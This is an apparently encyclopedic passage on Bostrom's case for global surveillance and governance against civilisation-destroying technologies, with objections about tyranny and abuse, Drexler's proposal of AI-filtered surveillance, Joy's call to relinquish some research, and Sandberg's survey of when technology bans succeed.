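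States have shown little interest in such an authority since then. Hughes notes that the United Nations had more than 100,000 peacekeepers in eighteen areas in the mid-2000s, but their missions were improvised and underfunded, and member states would not permit a permanent force able to enforce world law. Countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and, by Bostrom's account, achieved only limited disarmament, even though both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success. But industry could replace those chemicals, and no country relied on them to deter an invasion.

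Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, impose the necessary controls without anyone else's agreement. This would avoid decades of negotiation, but nobody could hold the superpower to the rules. It might also have to fight nuclear-armed rivals first.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

#### Lasting tyranny

Surveillance that can stop every terrorist can also stop every rebellion. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might also be no outside power left to remove it. In 1986, Drexler thought that only detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale could indefinitely stop others from developing nanotechnology. He wrote that if anything like a modern government ran it, such policing would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever.

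Drexler expected software that understands speech to let governments listen to everyone without employing half the population as listeners. He also feared that a totalitarian government might kill its people, because advanced AI and self-copying factories could replace the workers and soldiers that states have always needed. Bostrom raises a similar possibility, but adds that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, because automated police would keep them in power and automated industry could support everyone from a small share of its output.

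Bostrom's main reply is that refusing to build a surveillance system might not prevent tyranny. A careful project begun in calm times could take the place of a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush into during a crisis. He also argues that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Whether worldwide surveillance would do more good than harm depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a discovery that would devastate civilisation, and surveillance would prevent the devastation in 80% of those cases. Surveillance then lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. If it also adds a 0.1% chance each year of permanent dictatorship, the added risk over a century is about 9.5%, which outweighs the benefit if the two outcomes are equally bad. At 0.05% a year, the added risk is about 4.9%, which is smaller than the benefit. No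 government could estimate the chance of its own future abuses precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

#### Abuse by the watchers

Officers could use the recordings to blackmail people or follow political opponents. Bostrom would have both software and people monitor the officers, and would require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate. He calls this approach "structured transparency", in which each decision-maker sees only the information needed for a legitimate purpose.

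Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes a system in which AI would search raw surveillance data inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats. Human investigators would have a limited number of searches and would be allowed more if there were strong evidence of a serious threat, much as a court can order someone to hand over documents. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems would be more complex, offer more points of attack and be harder to trust.

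Limits on searches could prevent officers from viewing everyone's recordings. If they could open 10,000 recordings a day, they would need about 2,200 years to look once at each of eight billion people. But that limit would still let them follow every opposition leader in a country. The AI systems would also have access to everyone's data, so much would depend on who could change the definition of a threat.

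#### Lost experimentation

People who believe that everything they do is recorded may become more conventional, and those with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity. A world government could similarly make countries more alike. If every state had to follow the same rules, nobody could show that different rules worked better.

Bostrom answers that his argument supports only narrow powers. The police would need only to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global authority would need only to settle disputes that could end in devastation. Narrow powers would limit the rules but not what the cameras record, so a later government could use the same cameras to enforce many more rules.

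Bostrom calls the danger a reason for surveillance and global governance, but says people must weigh it against the reasons on the other side. He makes no overall recommendation. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises his proposed remedies, acknowledges that his argument is limited in this way.

### Joy's alternative: giving up some research

In an April 2000 essay, Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", which would limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Hughes). He was thinking of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he thought had made the country safer because others could easily have copied any weapons it developed.

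Joy accepted that relinquishment would need verification similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to monitor computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies do most of this research, so they would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a strong code of conduct and report violations even if this required great personal sacrifice. Joy recognised that checking becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, which is a discouraging precedent.

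Hughes prefers global regulation and, like Reynolds, objects that a complete ban would also stop work on defences, including vaccines, which people would need against natural outbreaks as well. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) considers the technologies inevitable and calls for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

The history of technology bans partly supports both sides. Sandberg finds in *Differential Technology Development* that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, for which there is little demand. Bans tend to fail when people strongly want something they can make cheaply and in private. The US government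 could not stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and decades of police work have not ended the illegal drug trade.

None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. But he found that bans restrict research more than use, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and a good reputation. Drug laws, for example, greatly reduced scientific study of the drugs, while many people kept taking them. Relinquishment might therefore delay a dangerous discovery by years, even if it could not prevent it.

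Sandberg and Bostrom would use such delays to develop protective technologies first. Bostrom rejects a general halt to research, because stopping invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, but he would discourage particular projects, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make secret bomb factories smaller and harder to find. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories did not need their own machines, and would expand background checks on people who work with dangerous germs. These measures would require governments to watch certain laboratories and suppliers instead of the whole population, but they would not stop an attacker who needed only glass, metal and a battery.
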